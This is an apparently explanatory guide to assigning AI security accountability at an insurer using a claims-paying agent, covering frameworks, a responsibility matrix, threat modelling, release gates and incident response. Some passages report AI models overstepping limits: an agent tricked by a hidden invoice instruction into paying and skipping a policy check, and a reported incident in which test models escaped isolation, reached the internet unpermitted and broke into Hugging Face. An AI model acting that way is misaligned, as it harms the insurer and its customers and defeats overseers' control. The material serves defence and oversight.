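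The model provider's share is harder to enforce. No supplier can rule out prompt injection, so being accountable for a model's susceptibility in practice means having to disclose it. Several of the framework's contributors supply models and stand to benefit from a narrow duty. This is still a reasonable way to divide responsibility, because only the insurer knows what its agent can reach.

The division of responsibility is more useful after a leak than during one, because CoSAI requires the deploying organisation to have a plan but does not assign detection or containment in this example. It offers a prompt that a company can paste into a language model to draft those assignments. This may save a few hours, but the people named in the draft still have to agree to it.

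### One accountable party, or two

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. It makes an exception for the most independent agents, as ranked on a scale adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Accountable for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything | Give information | User or organisation |
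| L1 | Start each action | Take single steps | User or organisation |
| L2 | Approve plans | Act after approval | Application developer |
| L3 | Watch actively | Act within guardrails | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Application developer and agentic provider together |
| L5 | Review afterwards | Decide across domains | Application developer and agentic provider together, with contract clauses on outcomes |

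The claims agent is at L4 if staff see only the cases it passes to them. Under the chief operating officer's compromise, in which staff approve each payment, it would be at L2. If every email led to a payment and each approval took a minute, staff would spend 33 hours a day on approvals, which is more than four full-time jobs. The insurer would therefore be under pressure to drop the approvals, and if it did, there would be two accountable parties instead of one.

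The evidence requirements have a similar problem. CoSAI lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. At L4 and L5, both companies are accountable for the same thing, the agent's behaviour, so CoSAI could not defend the arrangement there by saying that a layer contains many components and each still has one owner.

An agent's action depends on the model, the software that runs its tools and the limits set by the developer, and investigators may not be able to tell which of them caused a bad payment. That uncertainty is a reason to share responsibility, but it also makes a named owner more necessary, because otherwise each company can wait for the other to investigate.

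A better solution is to split the agent's behaviour into smaller parts. In its announcement of the framework, CoSAI (2026) did this for an agent that negotiates supply contracts. The platform provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's steps, and the developer is responsible for the guardrails on what it may agree to. The organisation is accountable for the business rules and for deciding when a person must step in. At the insurer, the supplier would be accountable if its agent software ignored a spending limit, and the AI leader would be accountable if nobody had set one.

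Sometimes the agent will pay a false claim even though every part worked as specified. The deploying organisation should own these failures by default, because it chose how much independence to give the agent. It may still be able to recover some of the money from its supplier, but CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to contracts, regulation and company policy.

The levels also describe how independently an agent acts, but not how much harm it could do. CoSAI's example of an L4 agent produces scheduled reports, yet an agent that pays out $500 at a time is also L4. The insurer should base its controls on the possible loss as well as the level.

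### ETSI's three roles

ETSI's December 2025 standard assigns duties to types of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system, deploying organisations put it into use or maintain it, and Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data. The standard also defines end-users and affected entities, but mostly as people to inform and protect.

One company can hold several roles. The insurer holds all three because it deploys the agent, built it around a rented model, and controls the claims and policy records. The supplier is a Developer, and probably also a Data Custodian for its copies of the settled claims. ETSI's instruction that Developers keep an audit trail therefore applies to both companies, with the supplier documenting the model and the insurer documenting the agent.

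The ETSI standard is a good list of what needs doing, but many of its provisions apply jointly to Developers and deploying organisations, so it is a poor guide to who is accountable when two companies are involved. The insurer could take the tasks from ETSI and assign them using CoSAI's one-owner rule.

ETSI is more specific about threats that a Developer finds but cannot resolve. The Developer must tell the deploying organisation, which must tell its end-users. The message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what the recipient can do about it. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for an earlier version of the standard, gives the example of an application that summarises documents and remains vulnerable to hidden instructions. Its operators need to know about this weakness so that they can add checks on PDF files.

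The insurer needs the same warning because its agent reads invoices. The supplier should tell the architect and the operators which attacks still succeed against the model, and the operators should tell claims staff which payments to double-check. Describing these attacks fully to customers would be unwise, because some may be looking for a way to cheat. Customers need to know that an AI system handles claims, what its limits are and how to ask for a person.

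### Customers can still hold the company liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried a version of the argument that handing work to a chatbot, or to the chatbot's supplier, also hands over the liability. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said customers could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

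Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

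The ruling shows that a company is liable to customers for what its chatbot tells them. It does not directly decide what happens when a supplier is at fault, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. CoSAI's account says the outcome arose because nobody inside the airline was responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That may be true, but the tribunal made no finding about how the airline had divided the work.

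The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since told businesses, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds, which is close to the insurer's case. The CMA expects someone with suitable experience to review the agent's exchanges regularly and check that the amounts are right.

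Insurance regulators take the same position. An August 2025 opinion on AI governance from EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, holds insurers responsible for the systems they use even if third parties developed them, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, is drafting rules for outside suppliers. The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), a July draft, would keep insurers fully responsible for compliance when they use another company's model.

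The July draft covers only pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), so it would not apply to the claims agent. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that an earlier draft included claims and fraud detection. The NAIC describes the July text as a first phase, so the insurer would be wise to prepare for a later phase that covers claims.

### What the contract has to cover

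Since customers will look to the insurer, its contract with the supplier mainly decides who bears the cost afterwards and whether the insurer can get help and information quickly. The two companies should agree on at least these points:

- Losses that nobody can trace. The insurer pays the customer first, and the contract fixes what share the supplier repays. Any cap on that share deserves a close look, since a year's fees might not cover a single day of false payments.
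- Autonomy. The insurer decides how independently the agent acts, and tells the supplier before it removes a human approval. CoSAI recommends accountability clauses only for L5, but the sharing begins at L4, so the clauses should too.
- Known weaknesses and updates. The supplier reports weaknesses by a set deadline and gives the insurer early access to new model versions, as ETSI recommends.
- Incidents. The supplier names a contact, promises a response time and keeps the logs that an investigation would need.
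- Evidence. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider is a model card, documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and a list of software components.
- Access. The insurer may test the agent, and its regulators may see information about the model. Where a supplier withholds details as trade secrets, EIOPA's opinion suggests audits, service-level agreements or tests instead, according to DLA Piper.
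- Claims data. The supplier uses the settled claims for this insurer only and deletes its copies when the contract ends.

The access clause is important because, under the NAIC draft, a regulator could bar insurers from using a model if its vendor failed to provide information on request. If regulators extended that rule to claims, the insurer could lose its agent because the vendor didn't respond. The contract should therefore also let the insurer leave if that happens.

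### The insurer's matrix

In the matrix below, A marks the accountable party, R marks those responsible for the work, C marks those to consult before a decision, and I marks those to inform afterwards. Each row has exactly one A. The CISO column includes the CISO's analysts.

| Task | CISO | AI leader | Architect | Operator | Red team | Compliance | Head of claims | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
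| Set the agent's purpose and payment limit | C | C | C | I | I | C | A, R | – |
| Vet the supplier and agree the contract | R | A | C | I | – | R | C | C |
| Design and change permissions, data flows and the system prompt | C | A | R | C | C | C | C | C |
| Approve data for training and lookups | C | C | R | I | I | C | A | R |
| Protect the model weights and report known weaknesses | I | I | I | I | I | I | – | A, R |
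| Attack the agent before release | A | I | C | C | R | I | I | C |
| Sign the release gate | A, R | C | C | C | C | C | C | I |
| Accept a remaining risk | C | C | C | I | C | C | A, R | – |
| Monitor the agent and keep logs | A | C | I | R | I | I | I | C |
| Respond to an attack, including pausing the agent | A | R | R | R | C | C | I | R |
| Keep the component list, evidence and review dates | C | C | R | R | R | A | C | C |

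The architect, the operator and the red team have no A in any row. They do much of the work, but each reports to an executive who controls the budget and can change the priorities.

The burst-pipe case would involve three rows. The head of claims would answer for the extension to household claims, the AI leader for the agent skipping the policy check, and the CISO for monitoring that missed the hidden instruction. The supplier would have to answer for the incident only if it had known of a particular weakness and not disclosed it.

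Three of the cells are open to dispute. The first makes the head of claims accountable for the data that trains the model and the records the agent looks up. The claims department created the records, and its staff are the most likely to recognise an invented claim among the settled ones. The choice also fits ETSI's description of a Data Custodian. Zhang and colleagues give data work to a data scientist and a data engineer, but the insurer's eight columns contain neither. The AI leader might seem a better choice, since data poisoning is a technical attack, but the architect and the supplier run the technical checks, and the head of claims decides which records they may use.

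Another awkward cell makes the CISO accountable for monitoring, although the operators who do it work for the AI leader. This looks like the accountability without control that CISOs complain about, but the AI leader would be a worse choice because the company judges AI leaders on delivery, which frequent alarms slow down. The CISO already holds the budget for attack monitoring, and should also decide what triggers an alarm and receive every alarm directly. If the AI leader can overrule the CISO on either point, the AI leader should be accountable instead.

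The third A, for the model weights, belongs to the supplier. Nobody at the insurer has access to the weights, so an internal owner would be accountable in name only. The insurer cannot discipline the supplier's staff, and customers whose claim details leak from the model will complain to the insurer, which is an argument for giving every A to an employee. The AI leader is therefore accountable for what the insurer can control, which is choosing the supplier, checking its evidence and replacing it if the evidence is poor.

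### Smaller firms

One case in ETSI's guide is a small retailer whose chatbot uses a language model rented from another company to recommend products and track orders. Such a shop has no CISO or red team. If it has an owner, an IT manager and a few sales staff, the eight columns become four.

| Party | Jobs | Accountable for |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Business owner, AI leader, compliance | Purpose and limits, supplier, data, testing, release, accepted risks, evidence |
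| IT manager | CISO, architect, operator | Design, monitoring, response to attacks |
| Outside tester, for a few days a year | Red team | Nothing, but does the testing |
| Model supplier | Model supplier | Model weights and known weaknesses |

Most of the Cs and Is disappear because people do not need to consult or inform themselves. Accountability for design also moves from the AI leader to the IT manager, because an owner acting as AI leader may lack the technical knowledge to answer for it. In the insurer's matrix the CISO is accountable for testing and the release gate, but here the acting CISO also designed the chatbot, so the owner should take over both, hire the tester and receive the findings directly.

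The architect's and the red team's jobs are the two to keep separate, because people who test their own design tend to try the attacks they already thought of while building it. ETSI recommends independent testers for similar reasons. A shop that cannot afford an independent tester could ask a technically minded colleague who did not build the chatbot to work through a public list of attacks.

There is also a case for separating the business owner from the person who judges the risk, as the insurer does. Small firms can rarely do this, and it matters less for them because an owner who accepts a risk stands to lose their own money. It matters more if the chatbot can reach customers' personal data, because customers would then bear part of the loss. In that case the owner should get the tester's written opinion before accepting the risk.

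Small organisations can also simplify the paperwork. ETSI's guide suggests a simple self-assessment checklist for suppliers, reusable templates for analysing threats, and a wiki page for recording findings. Negotiating is harder, because a large model supplier is unlikely to change its standard terms for a shop, but the owner can still compare suppliers before signing. If the only suitable model is poorly documented, ETSI's standard allows the shop to use it, but the shop must record its reasons, assess the risk and add its own controls.

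## Designing security in, and why adding it later fails

In the insurer's matrix, the architect designs the agent's permissions, data flows and system prompt, and the AI leader is accountable for them. Most of this work should be done before release, when a change affects nobody outside the project. Zhang and colleagues divide it among their eight roles. A business stakeholder starts the planning stage by defining what the system is for, usually with outside security experts. The architect leads the design stage. Data scientists, data engineers and software engineers then build the system, coordinated by an operations engineer, and the specialist security engineer takes over much of the work at deployment. Their worked example is a system that detects pedestrians, so the roles need some adapting for an agent that reads email.

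### Threats and data flows

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. ETSI requires both developers and deploying organisations to do this, and to repeat it when someone adds or changes a setting. Zhang and colleagues use STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six types of threat. The insurer's threat model might look like this.

| Threat | At the insurer | Design response |
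|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A stranger claims in a policyholder's name | Pay only into the bank account on file |
| Tampering | Invented claims enter the fine-tuning data | Record where each claim came from and who approved it |
| Repudiation (an action that nobody can prove) | No one can show why the agent paid $480 | Log the email, the lookups and the payment together |
| Information disclosure | The agent reveals a neighbour's policy | Limit lookups to the sender's own policy |
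| Denial of service | Junk email buries real claims | Limit the number of emails per sender |
| Elevation of privilege | A line in an invoice triggers a payment | Let ordinary code release the money |

The architect should write this with the head of claims, whose staff know what fraudsters try.

The hardest decision, in the last row, is what the agent may do while it reads text from a stranger. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, this would stop the claims agent from paying anyone, because every claim starts with a customer's email and a policyholder can file a claim but can't approve it.

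The architect can keep to the rule by splitting the job:

1. A model reads the email and the invoice and fills in a form with the policy number, date, type of damage and amount. It has no access to payments.
2. Ordinary code compares the form with the policy record and sends anything excluded or inconsistent to a person.
3. The payment system checks the limits and pays into the account on file.

A hidden instruction could still put a false amount on the form, but claims departments have long dealt with inflated invoices. The instruction could not bypass the second step, as the agent did with the burst pipe. The design is weaker where a policy's exclusions are written only in prose, because a model then has to interpret them. That model can work from the form and the policy, without seeing the email.

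### Permissions, identity, logs and a way to stop

ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions it needs on other systems, and that someone assess the risk of each permission. The claims agent needs to read the mailbox and request payments, but not to delete messages or change bank details. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the architect specifies such controls and the engineers implement them.

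The agent also needs its own identity. ETSI does not mention this, but six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend it in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys, and credentials that expire when the job is done. If the agent shared a claims handler's account, the logs would not show which of them made a payment, and the insurer could not lock out the agent without locking out the handler.

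ETSI requires an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts. For the agent's own logs, David C suggests storing the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be the first sign of an attack. The six agencies add that agents should have no write access to their own logs.

The architect also has to design a way to stop the agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised in August 2026 that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. ETSI requires tested plans for incidents and recovery but doesn't specify a stop switch. At the insurer, the operator should be able to revoke the agent's credentials in the payment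 system with one command. Revoking them works even if the agent ignores instructions. Queued payments should then wait for a person, and new emails should go to staff.

### What a daily cap changes

Suppose an attacker finds wording that reliably makes the agent pay, and all 2,000 of a day's emails contain it. With only the $500 limit on each payment, the insurer loses $1 million. If the payment system also caps the daily total at $20,000, payments stop after 40 emails and the insurer loses 2% as much. Both limits hold regardless of how well the model resists manipulation.

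The bound holds only if no one can use the agent's credentials to change the cap and the agent has no other way to move money. The payment system must also count payments that arrive at the same moment toward the cap. A rolling 24-hour total is better than a cap that resets at midnight, which would let an attacker take $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after.

A cap also has drawbacks. A daily cap of $20,000 covers 80 payments averaging $250, and further honest claims that day have to wait for a person. An attacker could reach the cap every morning just to cause delays. The cap limits daily losses but not the total, so an attack that nobody noticed for five days could still cost $100,000. Reaching the cap should therefore set off an alarm, though a patient thief might take $19,000 a day to avoid it. The head of claims, who sets the payment limit in the insurer's matrix,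 should choose the figure after looking at a normal month's payments.

The cap does not protect personal data, because leaking even one policy record is harmful. The insurer depends on the lookup restriction to protect that data.

### The release gate

ETSI requires organisations to test a system before deploying it, but it does not say who approves the release. The NCSC's May 2026 guidance comes closer to setting a condition for release. An agent is not ready if its owners cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the NCSC also wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy, the agent's access, its safeguards and the consequences. Organisations should settle these roles before connecting the agent to real systems or data.

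Conditions work best if a test can show whether the system meets them. The insurer might use these.

| Condition | Evidence | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The threat model is up to date | Each threat has a control or a signed risk acceptance | Architect |
| Limits hold outside the model | The payment system refuses $501, and refuses any payment that would take the day's total over $20,000 | Architect |
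| Lookups are restricted | A request for another customer's policy fails | Architect |
| The agent has its own identity | Revoking its credentials affects no employee | Operator |
| Logs are complete | Someone outside the project reconstructs a test payment from the logs alone | CISO's analysts |
| The stop works | In a rehearsal, the operator halts the agent and staff handle the mail for a day | Operator |
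| Testers have attacked the agent | Each serious finding is fixed or formally accepted | Red team |

As in the matrix, the CISO signs off on the gate, and the head of claims accepts any remaining risk and is accountable for the decision to deploy. This fits the NCSC's advice as long as both are named on the form before the agent handles real claims.

The gate should also apply to later changes. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A new use should prompt the same testing, even if the software hasn't changed. Under this rule, the insurer would have sent the extension to household claims back through the gate, where someone might have noticed the skipped policy check.

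### Why it is hard to add security later

A team that discovers prompt injection after launch often adds a filter, because that requires no redesign. But the model still receives instructions and data in one stream, so an attack that gets past the filter has the same effect as before. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

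*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested detection products against attackers who adapt to the defence. An automated attacker got past three of the products more than 90% of the time. It could see the detector's confidence score, which a fraudster usually can't, but human testers also produced hundreds of successful attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

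Some filters do much better. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reported that its filter cut the success rate of adaptive, human-written attacks to below 1% on one benchmark. However, the filter's developers wrote those attacks themselves, and people tend to test their own work less harshly than outsiders would.

Where a defence sits seems to matter more than how good it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine set-ups in which a model had to protect secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was ordinary application code that checked the model's output before it was sent, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Some late fixes can therefore work, because a team can add such a check late. But guarding a known secret is easier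 than recognising a false claim, which can look just like a true one. For payments, the nearest equivalent is a fixed limit, and adding one late means changing a payment system that other departments already use.

Permissions are hard to withdraw once a business depends on them. Suppose the claims agent has run for a year, the staff who used to read the emails have moved to other work, and the CISO now wants to take away the agent's power to pay. If a person needs five minutes per email, 2,000 emails a day take 167 hours, the work of about 21 full-time staff. The head of claims will resist, with good reason. The six agencies give a similar invented example, in which a purchasing agent gets broad access to reduce friction, other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool inherits all of the purchasing agent's powers. The insurer's gate includes a day without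 the agent partly because of this risk of dependence.

Missing logs are worse, because they can't be recreated later. After the burst-pipe payment, the insurer would want to know how many earlier claims contained hidden instructions. It may still have the emails, but perhaps not the version of the system prompt or the policy records that the agent saw at the time. Running the old emails through the agent again would not establish what it did the first time, because identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, as the six agencies point out.

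Poisoned training data can force a team to retrain the model. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all, and therefore requires them to document where public training data came from. The insurer needs the same records for its settled claims, because nobody can tell which claims to remove without them. Once the supplier has removed the suspect claims and repeated the fine-tuning, the insurer can test the result. ETSI also recommends being able to restore a known good state, but this is impossible if every saved version of the model learned from the same invented claims.

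### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of a new range of PCs. It saved an image of the screen every few seconds and used AI to make the images searchable. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers soon found that Recall stored the text it extracted from these images in an unencrypted database. Malicious software running under the user's account could have copied a record of months of that person's activity.

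Microsoft first made Recall opt-in instead of on by default. Then, days before the PCs went on sale in June, it held Recall back for more testing. In September 2024 it described a new architecture. Recall would encrypt the images and the database with keys protected by the computer's security chip, and process the data in memory isolated from the rest of Windows. Users would have to confirm their identity to open Recall, and could remove it altogether. A filter would try to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released Recall generally in April 2025, eleven months after first announcing it.

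Testers found that the filter still missed some card numbers. Anyone who knew the owner's PIN could browse the history. People who wrote to a Recall user had no say in whether the user's computer recorded their messages. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its messages by default on Windows.

Recall shows that a company can redesign a product late, at least if it has Microsoft's resources and has not yet released the product. The redesign mostly dealt with the original complaint by changing where the data was stored and what could read it. The filter, which had to recognise sensitive material by its appearance, was less reliable. We cannot know whether an earlier threat model would have saved the eleven months, but threat modelling usually catches problems like an unencrypted record of everything on a user's screen.

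### A recruitment chatbot at McDonald's

Ordinary companies make simpler mistakes. McDonald's restaurants in the United States recruit through a website where Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai, screens applicants. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into an old test account by guessing its very weak password. They found that the system didn't check whether an account was allowed to see the records it requested. They estimated that this exposed the details of up to 64 million applications.

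The researchers exploited a forgotten account and a missing permission check, so they did not need to manipulate the chatbot. The insurer's gate conditions are meant to catch both weaknesses. Paradox.ai said that nobody had used the account since 2019, that the company should have closed it, and that only the researchers had got in. It fixed both problems within about a day, although the account had been open for years.

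### Do late fixes cost 100 times more?

The study usually cited to show that flaws cost far more to fix after release than during design does not exist, according to the software writer Hillel Wayne in the newsletter Computer Things. Advocates of early security often say the cost is 100 times higher. One popular version, usually attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", says that an error costing 1 unit to correct in design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

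Laurent Bossavit traced the numbers to 1981 course notes in an online note, *Rubric*. The institute was a training programme inside IBM, not a research body. Any project data behind the numbers, if it ever existed, dates from 1981 or earlier. A companion note, also called *Rubric*, follows the citation into a 2007 book on security metrics. It also quotes a 2006 article in which the same institute supposedly found that errors cost only four to five times as much after release as in design, which contradicts the other version.

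A second line of evidence is older but better. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, 2016) traced nearly every citation to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work. Boehm used figures from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. Those projects were real, but the individual data points were never published, so nobody can check them.

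Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, with more than 47,000 logged defects. They compared how long developers took to fix mistakes at different stages. A typical design mistake took 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 13 in system testing. The only statistically significant rise was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix when developers found them while reviewing requirements and 24 when they found them in the first tests of the code. That is three times as long, far less than 100 times.

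The study is limited because its data stop before delivery, so it did not measure fixes after release, where the most dramatic claims apply. Menzies and colleagues reply that older studies showed steep rises even before delivery, and theirs did not. Most of the projects were also small, and every team followed the same disciplined method, with regular reviews. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in complex systems, and that a bad decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. None of the projects involved the kind of AI agent discussed here.

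Early checking also costs money. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that some mistakes are cheaper to find by running the software than by reading documents about it. A threat model won't reveal every way to fool the claims agent, and the insurer would waste money trying to build one that did.

The case for early security should therefore rest on the harm a flaw does before it is fixed, including permanent losses such as leaked data or missing logs, rather than on a multiplier for repair work. Moving the insurer's $500 limit into the payment system takes six weeks whether engineers do it before launch or after. If they wait until after launch, the agent pays claims for those six weeks under a limit that an attacker can persuade it to ignore. The argument is strongest for decisions about permissions, data flows, logs and training data, and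 weak for small faults that a developer can correct in minutes.

### Keeping review from slowing everything down

Product teams object that early review delays every project, including harmless ones. The complaint is fair at companies that use the same long questionnaire for every project. If a tool that tidies up meeting notes has to wait a month for approval, staff will start using it without asking, and the CISO will know less than before.

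The usual answer is to match the review to the risk. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advises organisations to choose controls only after deciding how much autonomy a system needs and how much risk they will accept. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The insurer could use three tiers, with deadlines for the reviewers as well as the project team.

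| Tier | Example | Review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts internal notes, with no customer data | Short checklist, completed by the project team | Same day |
| Medium | Reads customer data and drafts replies for staff to send | Threat model by the architect, read by one of the CISO's analysts | One week |
| High | Pays, changes records or writes to customers without approval | Every condition of the release gate | Agreed at the start of the project |

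Teams will be tempted to describe their systems as less risky than they are. The insurer can prevent most of this by basing a system's tier on the permissions it holds, which the CISO's analysts can look up. A request for a new permission would then move the system up a tier automatically. The head of claims would still have to report changes of purpose, because extending an agent to a new type of claim might need no new permission.

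Tiers do little to help the claims agent itself, because it belongs in the highest one. It can still start work early with less power. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The chief operating officer's compromise, in which staff approve each payment, would be a suitable first phase and would give the insurer a record of how often staff reject the agent's proposals. The agencies would probably want the agent to stay in that phase, because they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An insurer that lets an agent read personal details and pay claims unsupervised goes beyond that advice, and the head of claims should know this before signing.

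## Operating the system and handling incidents

After the CISO signs the release gate, the operators take over the claims agent. Their routine might look like this.

| When | Check | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Read the alarms, and compare 20 random payments with the emails behind them | Operator and a claims handler |
| Every month | Rehearse the stop | Operator |
| Every quarter | Compare the agent's permissions and components with the inventory | Operator and architect |
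| Before each model update | Repeat the release tests | Operator and red team |

The monthly rehearsal follows CoSAI, which asks for a stop test every month or after each deployment for agents that act without approval, and every quarter for agents whose steps people approve or supervise.

The daily sample is meant to catch slow frauds that set off no alarm. If 4 of a day's 80 payments are false, a random sample of 20 has a 69% chance of including at least one of them. The operator still needs a claims handler's help to recognise a false payment in the sample.

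The quarterly review should compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used. Suppose an engineer let the agent send calendar invitations during a trial that ended in spring. The agent no longer needs that permission, and removing it closes one route for sending data out.

CoSAI says the logs should record every human intervention and every attempt to cross a boundary, as well as tool calls. Under data law, these logs may count as records with their own retention rules, so the compliance officer should decide how long to keep them. Otherwise, an operator who is short of storage may delete evidence.

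### Finding unapproved AI use

The inventory lists only the systems that somebody reported. A claims handler who pastes customers' letters into a free chatbot is sending personal data to a tool that none of the controls on the claims agent cover. CoSAI holds the organisation accountable for finding such use, often called shadow AI, but doesn't specify who in the organisation should look for it.

It suggests monitoring network traffic to AI services and tracking what departments spend on AI subscriptions. At the insurer, the CISO's analysts could monitor the traffic and the finance department could track the spending. But traffic may show that a handler used a chatbot but not what they pasted into it, a personal phone may never connect to the office network, and free accounts don't appear in expenses. The CISO should be accountable for the search because the analysts hold most of the evidence,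 but the head of claims is better placed to ask why staff wanted the tool.

Blocking every tool would push some staff to use them on their phones. CoSAI recommends deciding in advance when a tool counts as a business application, based on how much people use it, how sensitive the data is and how far the business depends on it. One handler who uses a tool to tidy the grammar of internal notes can carry on under the normal usage rules. If ten handlers summarise medical letters with the same tool every day, it needs an owner, an entry in the inventory and a proper review. Handlers who report their own use shouldn't be penalised, or others will stop reporting theirs.

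### When the supplier changes the model

The agent can behave differently when the supplier replaces the model, even if the insurer hasn't changed its own software. CoSAI expects model providers to publish their versions and known weaknesses, but the insurer can't tell from a version number whether the new model handles burst pipes as the old one did.

The operator can test a new model on a fixed set of past insurance claims with known correct outcomes, plus attack emails written by the red team. Suppose the old model gets 490 of 500 claims right and the new one gets 492. The new model may have corrected eight old mistakes and made six new ones. If all six new mistakes would result in payment for damage that the policy excludes, the better score is misleading, so someone has to read the claims whose outcomes changed.

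These tests should cover the whole agent, because the same model can behave very differently in a different set-up. OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. An edit to the insurer's system prompt therefore needs the same tests as a new model.

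The insurer also needs time to act on a bad result. Its contract should require the supplier to keep the old version available for a set period after releasing the new one. If the supplier has to withdraw a version urgently, for example to fix a security weakness, staff can approve each payment themselves until the tests are complete.

### Which alerts go to whom

Large companies usually have a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks day and night. At the insurer, the CISO's analysts do this job. They know what an intrusion looks like but may not know how the agent normally behaves. The AI engineers know the agent but have less experience of attackers. The insurer could route its alerts as follows.

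| Alert | Goes first to | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the agent's credentials from an unknown computer | Security analysts | They suspect a thief, but engineers moved the agent to a new server last night |
| The agent asks for another customer's policy | Security analysts | They see a blocked attack, but a bad edit to the system prompt caused the request |
| The agent passes far more claims to staff after a model update | AI engineers | They blame the new model, but someone is flooding the mailbox |
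| Tool calls fail again and again | Both | Engineers assume a bug, and analysts assume an attack |
| Many similar payments just under $500 | Both, and the claims department | Analysts suspect a fraud ring, but there has been a hailstorm |

OpenAI has documented a case in which such warnings failed to prevent an incident. In July 2026, its models escaped their isolated environment during an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

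On July 5, responders investigating a crashed server found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and fixed some of the weaknesses. Even then, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. The tests resumed on July 7.

Each reaction is understandable on its own. A security analyst might see nothing unusual in scanning during a hacking test, since the test is supposed to produce it. An AI researcher might take messages between agents for a quirk of the models. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Its expanded monitoring system now notifies security and research staff together.

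The insurer could give each alert one owner but let both groups read every alert. For alerts marked "both", the owner should need the other group's agreement to close the case.

### Who may stop the agent

CoSAI gives an example table of five intervention tiers with response times, which are presumably upper limits. The last column below applies the tiers to the insurer, where software makes the fastest stops.

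| Tier | Trigger | Time and authority | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: soft guidance | Minor threshold breach | No fixed time; automated | Software prompts the agent to ask for a missing receipt |
| T2: active redirect | Approaching a boundary | 5 minutes; AI operations staff | The day's payments reach $15,000, and the operator sends further claims to staff |
| T3: pause and review | Policy breach | 1 minute; senior AI operations staff | The agent proposes an excluded payment, and software holds it |
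| T4: immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds; incident commander | The agent keeps requesting other customers' records, and software revokes its credentials |
| T5: emergency shutdown | Existential risk | Immediate; CISO or another executive | An outsider uses the agent's credentials, and software locks every account they open |

CoSAI's version gives the most senior people the least time to act, at ten seconds. That is barely enough to read an alarm, let alone judge whether it is real and halt the right system. An incident commander, who coordinates the response, usually takes up the role only after someone has declared an incident, and a CISO may be asleep or on a plane. "Existential risk" is also too vague a trigger for anyone to act on immediately.

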